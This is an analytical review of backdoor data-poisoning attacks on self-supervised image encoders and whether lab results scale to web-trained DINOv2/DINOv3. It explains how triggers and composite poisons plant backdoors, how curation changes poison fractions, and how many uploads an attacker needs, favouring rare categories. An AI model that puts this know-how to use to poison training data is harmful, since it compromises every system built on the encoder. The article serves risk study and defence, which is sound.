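# Can laboratory poisoning of image encoders predict the risk at web scale?

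## How image encoders learn from unlabeled web pictures, and what it means to poison them

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, which other systems use in place of the picture. Pictures with similar content should get similar embeddings. Meta's DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025) are among the best-known encoders, and their largest networks use embeddings of 1,536 and 4,096 numbers, respectively. One encoder can serve many purposes. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) kept their network frozen, meaning that they did not adjust it for each task, and still got top results in tasks as different as detecting objects and outlining them. Reusing one encoder saves a lot of computing, but it also means that a single flaw can reach every system that relies on that encoder.

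Older image models learned from photographs that people had labeled by hand. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn mostly from web photographs, without labels, through a method called self-supervised pretraining. Their makers can use hundreds of millions of pictures without paying anyone to label them or even look at them.

### Two views of one picture

Without labels, the training task has to come from the pictures themselves. Usually, the training program makes two altered views of the same photograph, such as a crop of a dog's head with the colors shifted and a blurry crop of its back, and adjusts the encoder so that both get similar embeddings. Over many millions of pictures, this pushes the encoder to represent whatever the two views have in common, which is mostly what the picture shows. But the encoder could also meet this goal by giving every picture the same embedding, and training methods differ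 a good deal in how they prevent that.

Contrastive learning trains an encoder by comparing pictures. The program draws a batch of pictures, makes two views of each and measures the similarity of their embeddings. For a view a with partner a′, a common form of the loss (the number that training reduces) is −log[exp(sim(a,a′)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(a,k)/τ)]. Here k runs over the partner and the views of all the other pictures, and τ is a constant that controls how heavily the views most similar to a count. The loss is small only when the embedding of a is much closer to its partner's than to those of the other pictures, so an encoder that gives every picture the same embedding has a high loss.

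Self-distillation, the method behind both DINO models, works without such comparisons. It gives two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, different views of the same picture. Each outputs a probability distribution over a large set of learned prototypes, which work like unnamed categories (DINOv3 has about 256,000). Training changes only the student, reducing −Σ p_teacher log p_student to pull its distribution toward the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. To keep the network from assigning every picture to the same prototype, *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) rebalances the teacher's outputs so that they spread over the prototypes.

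Masked-image training instead hides large parts of a picture, and the network learns to fill in the missing pixels. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train its encoder, Pixio.

An embedding doesn't include a category name, so a developer who wants a program that tells dog breeds apart runs a small set of labeled photographs through the finished encoder and fits a downstream classifier to the embeddings. The simplest kind is linear. It gives each category c a list of weights w_c and a constant b_c, scores an image with embedding z as w_c·z + b_c for each category, and picks the category with the highest score. This approach needs very few labels, which is a large part of its appeal. Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* promises easy tailoring with "a small amount of annotated data."

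### Poisons, triggers and backdoors

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) worked with ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of the ImageNet photo collection. In one experiment, they pasted a small colored square at a random spot on each of about 650 photographs of Rottweilers and left the rest of the training set unchanged. They pretrained an encoder on the mixture and then fitted a classifier on clean labeled photographs, in some runs only about 13 per category. On ordinary pictures, the classifier worked as well as one built on a clean encoder. But when they pasted the same square onto pictures of other things, the classifier labeled many of them as Rottweilers.

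The doctored photographs are the poisons. The square is the trigger, Rottweiler is the target category, and the hidden response to the square is a backdoor.

When a model learns from labeled data, an attacker can poison it by labeling a picture of a cat "dog." A self-supervised encoder gets no labels, so this attack instead relies on repeatedly showing the square with Rottweilers and with nothing else. Saha and colleagues suspect that the square is easy to learn because it looks nearly identical in both views, and that the encoder comes to treat it as part of what a Rottweiler looks like. If that is right, poisons of this type have to show the target category. Rottweiler pictures without the square would also plausibly weaken the attack, because they give the encoder plenty of other evidence about Rottweilers.

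That paper uses the usual threat model, or set of assumptions about the attacker. The attacker can publish pictures on the web, perhaps together with others, and expects some of them to end up in somebody's training set. The attacker can't interfere with the training and doesn't know the network's architecture or the training settings. The goal is to make a downstream classifier fail on pictures containing the trigger but work normally on all others, so that an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the attack. For the attack to work, somebody has to build a classifier that includes the target category, which the attacker must predict or leave to luck. The attacker then has to get the trigger into a picture it classifies, either as a sticker on a real object or as an edit to an uploaded file.

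These are modest powers, and publishing pictures costs little. Saha and colleagues were sure that nobody had inspected the billion Instagram pictures behind SEER, an encoder that Facebook trained in 2021. Many later training sets are curated, meaning software selects the images from a larger raw pool, but Gupta and Passerone (2026) warn in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* that these pipelines still draw on anonymous and unvetted sources. However, the researchers in the Rottweiler experiment put their poisoned images straight into the training set, which skipped the hard step of getting them there that a real attacker would face.

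### Count, fraction and share

The poison count m is the number of poisons in a training set of N images, and the poison fraction is f = m/N. If n of the images, including the poisons, show the target category, then the within-category share is s = m/n.

In a small balanced dataset, the number of poisons, their fraction of the dataset (f) and their share of the target category (s) are proportional to one another. ImageNet-100 has about 1,300 images in each of its 100 categories, so n = N/100 and s = 100f. The 650 poisons were 0.5% of the dataset and half of the Rottweiler images. Halving the number of poisons would halve both proportions. Varying the number of poisons in such a dataset can therefore show that more poisons make a stronger attack, but not whether the attack worked because there were 650 of them, because they made up 0.5% of the data, or because half the Rottweiler images had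 a square on them.

The share of the target category that a given poison fraction represents depends on the dataset. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, has 50,000 training images in 10 categories, so a poison fraction of 0.5% means 250 poisons, or only 5% of the target category. In the full ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and 1.3 million images, Saha and colleagues had to poison every picture in the target category to reach 0.1%.

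Web-scale training sets are a hundred or more times larger still. In *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild*, Goyal, Caron and colleagues (2021) trained SEER on about a billion random public Instagram pictures from outside the EU, without curating them or removing duplicates. Most later teams collected far more than they kept. Oquab and colleagues gathered their raw pool from crawled web pages, while Siméoni and colleagues used public Instagram posts. In *SigLino*, Chaybouti, Narayan and colleagues (2025) selected OpenLVD200M from two existing web collections. Their case is slightly different because they used the set to train a network to imitate two finished encoders, one of them DINOv3. In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) assembled the newest set in the table, for LingBot-Vision, an encoder from July 2026. The last column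 gives the number of poisons an attacker would need to match the 0.5% in the Rottweiler experiment.

| Training set | Raw pool | Final size | 0.5% of final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 50,000 | 250 |
| ImageNet-100 | none | about 127,000 | about 640 |
| DINOv2 | 1.2 billion | 142 million | 710,000 |
| LingBot-Vision | about 2 billion | 161 million | about 800,000 |
| OpenLVD200M | 2.3 billion | 200 million | 1 million |
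| SEER | about 1 billion | about 1 billion (no curation) | 5 million |
| DINOv3, largest part | about 17 billion | 1,689 million | 8.4 million |

These sizes are still current. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (November 2026) lists DINOv3 as the latest of its line. Newer encoders have come from other projects. Pixio, from December 2025, learned from 2 billion web images. Csákány (2026) presented Clipstral on November 30, 2026, but it learns to match pictures and videos with text, so it doesn't belong in a table of image-only training. *Scaling Language Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained image-only networks with up to 7 billion parameters, on data that Siméoni and colleagues say was not curated, and found no sign of saturation.

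If the same 650 poisoned Rottweiler pictures were placed in the largest part of the DINOv3 data, they would fall from one image in 200 to one in 2.6 million. Their share of the Rottweiler category would depend on how many other Rottweilers the data contain, which nobody knows. If there were 20,000 others, the poisons would make up about 3% of the category. For a rarer subject with 1,000 clean pictures, 650 poisons would make up 39%. Web data are this lopsided. Yang and colleagues found their raw pool full of product shots and images of text, and *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), a follow-up to SEER, describes random Instagram data as centered on people. Unlabeled data also have no list of categories. The developer of the downstream classifier decides, perhaps years later, whether the category is "Rottweiler" or just "dog," and the share changes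 with that decision.

Saha and colleagues suggested that a much larger dataset could contain many poisoned images even if they made up a low fraction of the total, so a few hundred might be enough for an efficient attack. Their own experiments used no more than 1.3 million images.

### From the web page to the training batch

Curation complicates things further, because it changes the count and the fraction at the same time, and not always in the same direction. Say a curation step turns a raw pool of N images with m poisons into a training set of N′ images with m′ poisons. The enrichment factor is the poison fraction afterward divided by the poison fraction before:

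E = (m′/N′) / (m/N) = (m′/m) × (N/N′)

The first term on the right is the survival rate of the poisons, and the second is the factor by which the pool shrank. If poisons survive at the same rate as other pictures, E is 1 and the poisoned fraction does not change. The step amplifies the attack if E is above 1 and weakens it if E is below 1. For DINOv2 the pool shrank by a factor of about 8.5, so E cannot exceed about 8.5, even if every poison survives. For the largest part of the DINOv3 data the limit is about 10.

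Suppose an attacker has 10,000 poisons in the DINOv2 raw pool, or one image in 120,000, and 30% of them survive curation. The 3,000 that remain are now about one image in 47,000, because curation removed a larger share of the clean pictures, so E is about 2.5. Curation hurt the attacker by reducing the number of poisons, but helped by raising their fraction of the dataset. Its effect on the within-category share can't be determined without knowing how many clean pictures of the target category survived.

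Training programs don't always draw every image in the final dataset equally often. In DINOv3, 10% of the training batches contain only ImageNet pictures, and the 1,689 million web images are one of several sources for the rest. Yang and colleagues note that training for both DINO models can repeat images from standard test collections as many as 100 times. A poison from the web then makes up a smaller share of the training batches than of the files on disk. LingBot-Vision, by contrast, draws every image with equal probability. The number of passes over the data also varies. SEER's training run drew about a billion images from a billion, so a poisoned image would have appeared roughly once, whereas Pixio's drew 20 billion from 2 billion, or about ten times per image on average.

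An estimate of the real risk depends heavily on whether an attack's success is determined by the number of poisoned pictures, their fraction of the training set, or their share of the pictures in the targeted category. If the number matters, a few hundred could be enough against any of the sets in the table, and curation can only hurt the attacker, since it removes poisoned pictures and never adds any. If the fraction matters, the attacker needs hundreds of thousands or millions of pictures, though fewer if curation removes a larger share of the clean pictures than of the poisoned ones. If the share within the category matters, common subjects are fairly safe, but rare ones may take few pictures to attack. The estimate also requires knowing how the relevant quantity changes between the web page and the training batch.

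## What the laboratory attacks on small image sets did and found

The Rottweiler attack was one of ten. Saha and colleagues paired each of ten ImageNet-100 categories, including laptops, geese and gas masks, with a different trigger and trained a new set of encoders for each pair. Every trigger was a blurry patchwork of random colors measuring 50 by 50 pixels, which covers about 5% of the standard 224-by-224-pixel input picture for these encoders.

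Three of the training methods, MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, match two views of a picture. MoCo v2 uses contrastive learning, while BYOL uses a student and a teacher, like the DINO models. MSF extends BYOL by also pulling each view toward the embeddings of similar pictures. The researchers used each method to train a ResNet-18, a small network with about 11 million parameters. They then fitted a linear classifier to each encoder, using 1% of the labels, and pasted the trigger onto all 5,000 validation photographs.

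### A backdoor of very uneven strength

Only 50 of those photographs show the target category, so the trigger could cause errors on the other 4,950. With clean encoders, the classifiers wrongly assigned an average of 13 to 23 of these to the target category, or less than 0.5%. With poisoned encoders, the average rose to 461 for MoCo v2 (9.3%), 830 for MSF (16.8%) and 1,442 for BYOL (29.1%). Poisoning didn't reduce accuracy on photographs without the patch.

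Results varied widely around these averages. The BYOL backdoor captured 3,682 photographs (74%) for gas masks but only 289 (6%) for vacuum cleaners. With MSF, the count ranged from 2,520 for ambulances to 14 for Rottweilers. The Rottweiler attack failed completely, since the clean encoder had produced 15. Each category had its own patch, so the results don't show whether the category or the patch made the difference. An attacker who publishes pictures and waits for somebody to train on them gets only one result, which could fall anywhere in this range.

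More clean labels strengthened the backdoor. When Saha and colleagues fitted the classifiers on 10% of the labels instead of 1%, the averages rose to 12% for MoCo v2, 30% for MSF and 38% for BYOL. This makes sense if the flaw is in the embeddings, because a better classifier learns more precisely where the target category lies, and the triggered pictures lie there too.

### Why the patch has to appear in both views

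Saha and colleagues attribute the attack's success to two things: the patch makes two views easy to match, and it occurs only with the target category. One of their experiments tests the second part of this explanation by putting the patch on 5% of the training pictures, chosen at random from all categories. Accuracy on patched pictures fell by about 5 points, roughly the same drop as in the earlier MoCo v2 attack, which used a tenth as many poisons. They believe this is because the encoder had no single category to associate with the patch.

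For the first half, they compared methods that don't match views. Jigsaw trains a network to put shuffled pieces of a picture in order, and RotNet trains it to tell how far a picture has been turned. Both produced about 60 false positives, barely more than their clean versions did. But these encoders were so poor, with about 20% accuracy, that the lack of a backdoor doesn't prove much. MAE, a masked-image method, is a better comparison because its accuracy was high. Its false positives rose from 13 to 82 (1.7%). However, the researchers adjusted the whole MAE network on clean labeled pictures instead of freezing it, which may have weakened the backdoor. They didn't determine whether this or the lack of view matching explained the result.

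Training crops each picture at random, so the patch is sometimes in only one of the two views. The encoder then has to give similar embeddings to a Rottweiler with the patch and a Rottweiler without it, which might teach it to associate the patch with Rottweilers. In their most informative test, the researchers checked this by changing MoCo v2 so that one view came from the poisoned photograph and the other from the same photograph without the patch. The average number of false positives fell from 461 to 52, or about 1%. It was 47 when they also put the patch in both views of some randomly chosen pictures, so that the encoder would still learn to recognize it.

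The attack therefore seems to need the patch in both views. This fits their explanation, since a patch in only one view doesn't help the encoder match the two. The encoder can match them by the dog and may even learn to ignore the patch.

### How later attacks changed the method

Most later papers measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered test pictures that the downstream classifier puts in the target category. Saha and colleagues' percentages above are comparable to this rate. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) states that Saha and colleagues' original false positives convert to a success rate of less than 10%, but that is true only of MoCo v2.

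Their own attack, CorruptEncoder, puts the trigger and a cut-out object from the target category on the same unrelated background. Often one of the two random crops contains the trigger and the other contains the object, so the encoder can match the crops only by treating the trigger and the object as alike. This is consistent with the one-view test, where both views still showed the dog and the encoder could match them on that instead.

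In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) join a target picture to a picture of something else that contains the trigger. Matching crops from the two halves also teaches the encoder to ignore whatever surrounds the trigger, so it no longer recognizes a panda with the trigger as a panda. Weaker attacks often fail because the encoder still recognizes the original object.

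Other researchers redesigned the trigger. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) presents CTRL, an attack whose trigger is a faint color pattern across the whole picture, so that every crop contains some of it. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a second network to generate a faint trigger, and kept improving it against a stand-in encoder trained in the way they expected the victim to train theirs.

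*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) used no trigger. Its attack makes downstream classifiers misclassify specific clean images the attacker chose in advance, so its success rates aren't comparable with those of trigger-based attacks and don't belong in the table below.

Work from 2026 has mostly tested old attacks or moved to new tasks. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, May 2026) ran six existing attacks in the same setup. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) attacked networks that group pictures without labels. It measured how much the trigger damaged the grouping, not how often pictures landed in a chosen category.

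| Attack | Training images | Poison fraction | Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, Saha and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 0.5% | MoCo v2, MSF, BYOL | 9–29% (averages) |
| CTRL, Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1% | SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam | 62–85% |
| CTRL, Li and colleagues | ImageNet-100, shrunk to 64×64 pixels | 1% | SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam | 20–39% |
| CorruptEncoder, Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 0.5% | MoCo v2 | 72–96% |
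| Bi-level optimization, Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1% | SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam | 85–95% |
| Bi-level optimization, Sun and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 1% | SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam | 96–99.8% |
| Noisy Alignment, Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5% | MoCo v2, BYOL, SimSiam, SimCLR | 73–86% |
| Noisy Alignment, Chen and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 0.5% | MoCo v2, BYOL, SimSiam, SimCLR | 65–97% |
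| Noisy Alignment, rerun by Dai and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1% | MoCo v2, BYOL, SimSiam, SimCLR | 88% to nearly 100% |
| Clustering attack, Zhou and colleagues | three sets of 13,000–19,500 | 5–20% | Contrastive Clustering | not comparable |

SimCLR is another contrastive method, and SimSiam is a simpler relative of BYOL. Two of the table's entries differ from the papers' own summaries. Chen and colleagues give their CIFAR-10 fraction as 0.5%, but they used about 2,500 poisons in 50,000 images, which is 5%. Li and colleagues report a success rate of at least 99%, which they reached on CIFAR-10 by making the trigger five times as strong at test time as in the poisons. The table gives the results for their default setting, where the trigger is twice as strong.

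### The same attack in different hands

Several of the teams in the table also ran each other's attacks on ImageNet-100, and their results often disagree. The increase in the table, from a backdoor that works less than a third of the time to one that almost always works, may therefore not reflect steady progress.

| Attack | Original paper | Zhang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
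|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 9–29% | 6% | 6–14% | 34–70% | near chance |
| CTRL | 20–39% | 29% | 36–47% | 0–5% | near chance |
| CorruptEncoder | 72–96% | – | – | 20–55% | not run |
| Bi-level optimization | 96–99.8% | – | – | 32–78% | about 80% |
| Noisy Alignment | 65–97% | – | – | – | 85% to nearly 100% |

The results for the original patch attack differ strikingly between studies. With MoCo v2, a ResNet-18 and about 650 poisons, it succeeded 9% of the time for Saha and colleagues, 6% for Zhang and colleagues and 51% for Chen and colleagues. The choice of target category may explain part of the difference, because results varied widely between categories in the first study. The way each team fitted its classifier may also explain part of it.

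One known cause for CTRL is that many training programs blur some of the views, which damages a faint trigger. When Chen and colleagues switched the blur off in their CIFAR-10 runs, CTRL's success rate rose from 11–22% to 40–81%. Whether the attack works can therefore depend on an ordinary training setting that the attacker neither controls nor knows. The success rate also varied with the type of network. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, it was 85% with ResNet-18 but 38% with ShuffleNet-V2, although they describe CTRL as insensitive to network type.

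CorruptEncoder did no better than chance when Dai and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10. They argue that it works only if the training set has no clean pictures of the target category, because these interfere with the attack. If so, the attack would be of little use against web data, which contain pictures of almost everything. In most of the original tests, Zhang and colleagues used a target category that was missing from the training set. In one test, however, the training set included the target, a breed of mountain dog, and the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

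These results might differ because the poisons made up different shares of their categories. ImageNet-100 has about 1,300 pictures per category, so 650 poisons would be about a third of all pictures showing the mountain dog. The CIFAR-10 test had about 500 poisons and some 5,000 clean pictures of trucks, so the poisons made up less than a tenth. This is only a guess, because neither team varied the share on its own and the two tests also differ in picture size and several other ways.

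Chen and colleagues found that the bi-level attack's CIFAR-10 trigger fooled classifiers 80–90% of the time even when the encoder had never trained on poisoned images, so the poisoning added little. After correcting for this, they credited the backdoor with only 9–18% on CIFAR-10 and 23–47% on ImageNet-100. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, report that the trigger succeeds on clean encoders at only about chance level. The difference between the trigger's effect and the poisoning's matters for estimating the risk of web data, because an attacker whose trigger fools clean encoders doesn't need to poison anything.

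Noisy Alignment has replicated best so far. Dai and colleagues got success rates at least as high as those originally reported with all four training methods, although the rate fluctuated noticeably during training. These results are the best evidence that a modest number of poisons can plant a strong backdoor in an encoder of this size, and that the result doesn't depend on one team's settings.

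### How far the tests reach

Zhang and colleagues also trained encoders on MSCOCO, which shows everyday scenes with many objects, and on SUN397, a collection of places. CorruptEncoder still succeeded more than 90% of the time. These pictures are closer to what people post online than ImageNet's photographs of single objects. But the target was the African hunting dog, which is probably rare or absent in both sets, so few if any clean images of it would have competed with the poisoned ones.

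These attacks cover a narrow range of training set sizes. The largest set in any of them is the full ImageNet, with 1.3 million pictures, on which Saha and colleagues' attack had a weaker effect. Zhang and colleagues varied the size of their training set, but only within ImageNet. Among newer studies, Chen and colleagues and Dai and colleagues used nothing larger than ImageNet-100 for image-only training, and Zhou and colleagues used at most 19,500 pictures.

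At the lowest fraction, 0.05% or about 65 poisons in ImageNet-100, the original patch attack had almost stopped working. Stronger attacks still work at somewhat higher fractions. Noisy Alignment succeeded more than half the time at 0.2% of ImageNet-100, or about 250 pictures. CTRL succeeded 12% of the time at 0.1% of CIFAR-100, or 50 pictures. CIFAR-100 is a set of tiny pictures in 100 categories, so chance would be 1%.

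Chen and colleagues cite a much lower figure, from an attack that needed to poison as little as one millionth of the training data. It targeted models that learn from pictures with captions, where the attacker can write the name of the target category in the caption of a picture containing the trigger. Dai and colleagues left such attacks out of their comparison because changing a caption is much like changing a label, which makes the attack easier. The figure can't be carried over to DINOv2 or DINOv3, which are trained differently.

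No published study appears to have poisoned a from-scratch training run on the scale of DINOv2 or DINOv3. DINOv2's training set is about 110 times the size of ImageNet and 1,100 times the size of ImageNet-100. The largest part of the DINOv3 data is about 1,300 times the size of ImageNet and 13,000 times the size of ImageNet-100. According to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), the biggest DINOv2 network has 1.1 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as a ResNet-18, and the biggest DINOv3 network has 6.7 billion, about 600 times as many.

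Limited computing power is the obvious reason for using small image sets. Saha and colleagues chose ImageNet-100 and a small network to keep the computing for a broad study manageable, and Zhang and colleagues also cite limited computing resources. Attack research needs many runs because each new category, trigger or poison count means training another encoder, and Zhang and colleagues trained more than 220 encoders.

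There are easier ways to put a backdoor into an encoder. In *DSBA* (2026), for example, the attacker is the organization that trains the encoder and gives it to others, so it controls the whole process. Such attacks are a reason to be careful about whose encoder one downloads, but they don't show whether a stranger's pictures could compromise an encoder that a company trains honestly.

650 poisoned images would make up about 0.0005% of DINOv2's training set, roughly a hundredth of the lowest fraction in any of these image-only experiments.

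## How many pictures of the target category an attacker needs

An attacker who can falsify labels doesn't need any pictures of Rottweilers, because a false label ties the patch to the category directly. Without labels, the attacker has to obtain pictures that look like Rottweilers and add the patch to them, and may need enough of these to compete with all the unpatched pictures of Rottweilers in the training set.

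A simplified model shows why the look of the target matters. Suppose the trigger shifts the embedding of every picture by the same vector d. A linear classifier with weights w_c for category c then changes its score for c by w_c·d. To move a picture from category c to the target category t, w_t·d − w_c·d has to be larger than c's lead over t on the clean picture. The developer sets the weights using clean labeled photographs, so the attacker can only influence d, which has to point toward where the encoder puts pictures of the target.

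### A patch with no target

In their untargeted test, Saha and colleagues put patches on about 6,500 random pictures instead of pictures of one category. Accuracy fell by only about 5 points on average across the five patches they tried, but one patch lowered it by 16 points, another had no effect, and the other three lowered it by between 2 and 4 points. They believe the encoder tied the patch to no category, which is plausible, but they published only the accuracies, not which categories the wrong answers fell into. That breakdown would be most interesting for the patch that lowered accuracy by 16 points, since the same patch lowered it by only 11 in the targeted Rottweiler attack. The encoder may by chance have placed that patch close to some category. That might be enough for an attacker who only wants to cause errors, but one who wants a particular category can't rely on it.

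### From 1,300 source pictures to one

The attacks vary widely in how many pictures of the target category they start with. Saha and colleagues patched half of the category's pictures in their main attack. When they patched all of them, roughly 1,300, the average number of false positives with MoCo v2 rose from 461 to 1,683, or 34% of the pictures that could be mistaken for the target category.

Zhang and colleagues needed only three pictures for CorruptEncoder. They cut out the object in each by hand and reused it on different backgrounds, so each object appeared in more than 200 poisons. Liu and colleagues used 50 pictures for the 500 poisons in their CIFAR-10 tests. Chen and colleagues went back to using many pictures for Noisy Alignment, with as many target pictures as poisons.

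The lowest number comes from *ESTAS* (Xue and Lou, 2022), which used a single unlabeled picture of the target category. But the attacker in *ESTAS* trains the encoder, and can therefore paste the trigger on after random cropping, so that no crop cuts it off, and add loss terms that pull triggered views toward the target picture. Someone who only publishes pictures on the web can do neither. *ESTAS* shows that one picture can be enough to steer an encoder when the attacker has full control, but it is little evidence of how many pictures an attacker without that control would need.

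The table gives results for ImageNet-100, except for PoisonedEncoder, which Liu and colleagues tested mainly on smaller pictures.

| Attack | Source pictures of the target | Poisons | Poisons per source picture | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on half the category | about 650 | about 650 | 1 | 9–29% |
| Patch on the whole category | about 1,300 | about 1,300 | 1 | 34% (MoCo v2 only) |
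| Noisy Alignment | about 650 | about 650 | about 1 | 65–97% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 50 | 500 | 10 | not comparable |
| CorruptEncoder | 3 | 650 | about 217 | 72–96% |
| ESTAS | 1 | attacker runs the training | – | over 99% |

Across attacks, the number of source pictures hardly predicts success. Zhang and colleagues used 650 source pictures each for the original patch attack and CTRL, and their own attack did far better than both with only three. How an attacker combines the target with the trigger seems to matter much more.

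### What it costs to start from few pictures

Within a single attack, more source pictures do help, at least up to a point. CorruptEncoder's success rate rose as Zhang and colleagues increased the number of reference pictures from one to four. They also built an improved version, CorruptEncoder+, that uses additional pictures of the target. In a test on pet photographs targeting the Havanese dog breed, the success rate was 72% with the three original pictures alone. With the total number of poisons unchanged, it rose to 80% with one additional picture, 94% with five and 98% with ten.

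They explain that the encoder learns to treat the trigger like the three reference objects, so the downstream classifier puts triggered pictures in whatever category it assigns to those objects. If it misclassifies the reference Havanese as another breed, it labels triggered pictures as that breed too, and the attack misses its target. CorruptEncoder+ joins each reference picture to other pictures of the same category, which pulls the reference picture's embedding toward the middle of the category. These extra poisons carry no trigger, so only a limited number are worth making. With five additional pictures, the success rate was about 94% when 130 or 260 of the 650 poisons were of this kind, but fell to 88% at 390.

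Noisy Alignment needed more target pictures. In tests on CIFAR-10, its success rate stopped improving at around 1,000, less than half the number of poisons in the default setup (2,500). About 200 pictures of other things were enough for the other half of each composite image.

Liu and colleagues saw the same rise and then plateau. They also added variety without new pictures by changing the layout. PoisonedEncoder joins a target picture to another picture, with the target on the left, right, top or bottom. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked 40–60% of the time with a single layout and 80% with all four. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the difference is only a few successes, but the result was similar on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures (20–40% with one layout and 70% with all four).

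So having few pictures of the target category mostly makes the attack less reliable. Xue and Lou give an extreme example with BadEncoder, an older attack that tampers with a finished encoder. When they picked its one target picture at random, it reached a success rate above 90% only about 8% of the time. An attacker who controls the encoder can try another picture, but that isn't possible for one who has to publish the poisons and wait for somebody to train on them.

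There is also some doubt about how well the three-picture attack works. Chen and colleagues ran the improved version with the original reference pictures and got a success rate of only 20–55% on ImageNet-100. Success reached 60–80% early in training but then often declined. Their own attack, Noisy Alignment, uses hundreds of target pictures and did better in the same comparison, but nobody has shown that the number of pictures is the reason.

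Reuse also reduces variety. Hundreds of poisoned images built from three cut-out dogs resemble one another more than 650 photographs of different dogs do, so software that looks for edited copies might detect them more easily.

### Finding the pictures is easy

Some of these papers treat the supply of target pictures as a serious obstacle. Zhang and colleagues write that collecting hundreds of them takes substantial manual effort. Xue and Lou estimate the work by assuming that the attacker looks through an unsorted dataset one picture at a time. In ImageNet-100, where one picture in 100 shows the target, the attacker has to look at about 100 pictures to find one example, and more than 10,000 to collect roughly 130, or 0.1% of the dataset. They consider looking at each picture about as much work as labeling it.

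This estimate greatly overestimates the work for a web attacker, who can find thousands of Rottweiler pictures with an image search, photograph the dogs, or use an image generator. The effort of sorting matters to someone who has to find target pictures in the victim's unlabeled data, but a web attacker adds new pictures instead.

The new pictures don't have to come from the same collection as the training data either. Chen and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet-100 but took the target pictures from elsewhere. When these came from another part of ImageNet, the attack succeeded 77% of the time with MoCo v2 and 84% with SimSiam, down from 85% and 97%. When they came from CIFAR-10 or STL-10, two sets of much smaller pictures, the rates were between 43% and 59%.

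### Outnumbering the natural pictures

Saha and colleagues altered pictures that were already in the dataset, so each poisoned Rottweiler replaced a clean one, and 650 alterations were enough to poison half of a category of 1,300. A web attacker can only add pictures. Adding 650 would poison a third of the category, and reaching half would take 1,300. Poisoning the whole category, which gave the strongest result in their study, is impossible on the web unless no natural pictures of it exist.

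If a fraction q of the N natural pictures in a pool show the target category, and the attacker adds m poisons that also show it, the within-category share is

s = m/(qN + m)

and the number of poisons needed for a given share is

m = qN × s/(1 − s).

For poisoned pictures to make up half of a category, an attacker needs to upload as many as there are natural pictures. DINOv2's raw pool had 1.2 billion pictures, so a category that appears in 0.01% of them has 120,000 natural pictures and takes 120,000 uploads. A category with 2,000 natural pictures takes 2,000. The table gives the number of uploads for other shares, assuming that every upload reaches the pool.

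| Natural pictures of the target | Prevalence in the pool | Uploads for a 10% share | Uploads for 50% | Uploads for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1%, as in ImageNet-100 | 1.3 million | 12 million | 108 million |
| 120,000 | 0.01% | about 13,000 | 120,000 | about 1.1 million |
| 20,000 | 0.0017% | about 2,200 | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.00017% | about 220 | 2,000 | 18,000 |

A determined person could prepare and publish 2,000 pictures. Publishing 120,000 would take automation and probably many accounts, and 12 million looks out of reach for nearly anyone. If an attack has to poison the same share of the target category as in the laboratory, only rare categories are realistic targets. Even with that share matched, the 2,000 uploads would be one picture in 600,000 across the whole dataset, a poison fraction about 3,000 times lower than the 0.5% in the main ImageNet-100 experiment.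 Whether the attack would still work depends on whether the encoder is affected by the poisoned share of the category or the poisoned fraction of the dataset.

### How common rare categories are

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five collections of captioned pictures, including LAION-400M, whose pictures come from crawled web pages. They took the concepts from 27 standard tests, which include sets of bird species, car models, aircraft and dishes. To count a concept, they searched the captions for its name and used a tagging program to look for it in the pictures.

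In all five collections, a few concepts were very common and a large fraction were rare. Largely the same concepts were common in each, although the collections' makers had gathered and filtered them in quite different ways. It's therefore reasonable to expect a similar long tail of rare concepts in the pools behind DINOv2 and DINOv3. The true tail is probably even longer, because the count included only concepts that appeared in somebody's test.

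This supports the view that an attacker could find many categories small enough to outnumber, but it doesn't show how many pictures any particular category would take. That would require counting the category's pictures in the specific pool, which an attacker would have trouble doing. Udandarao and colleagues found that concepts often appear in a picture but not in its caption, or the other way around. An image-only encoder learns from every Rottweiler in the pool, including those on pages that never mention the breed, so a search by name could badly underestimate how many pictures the attacker has to outnumber.

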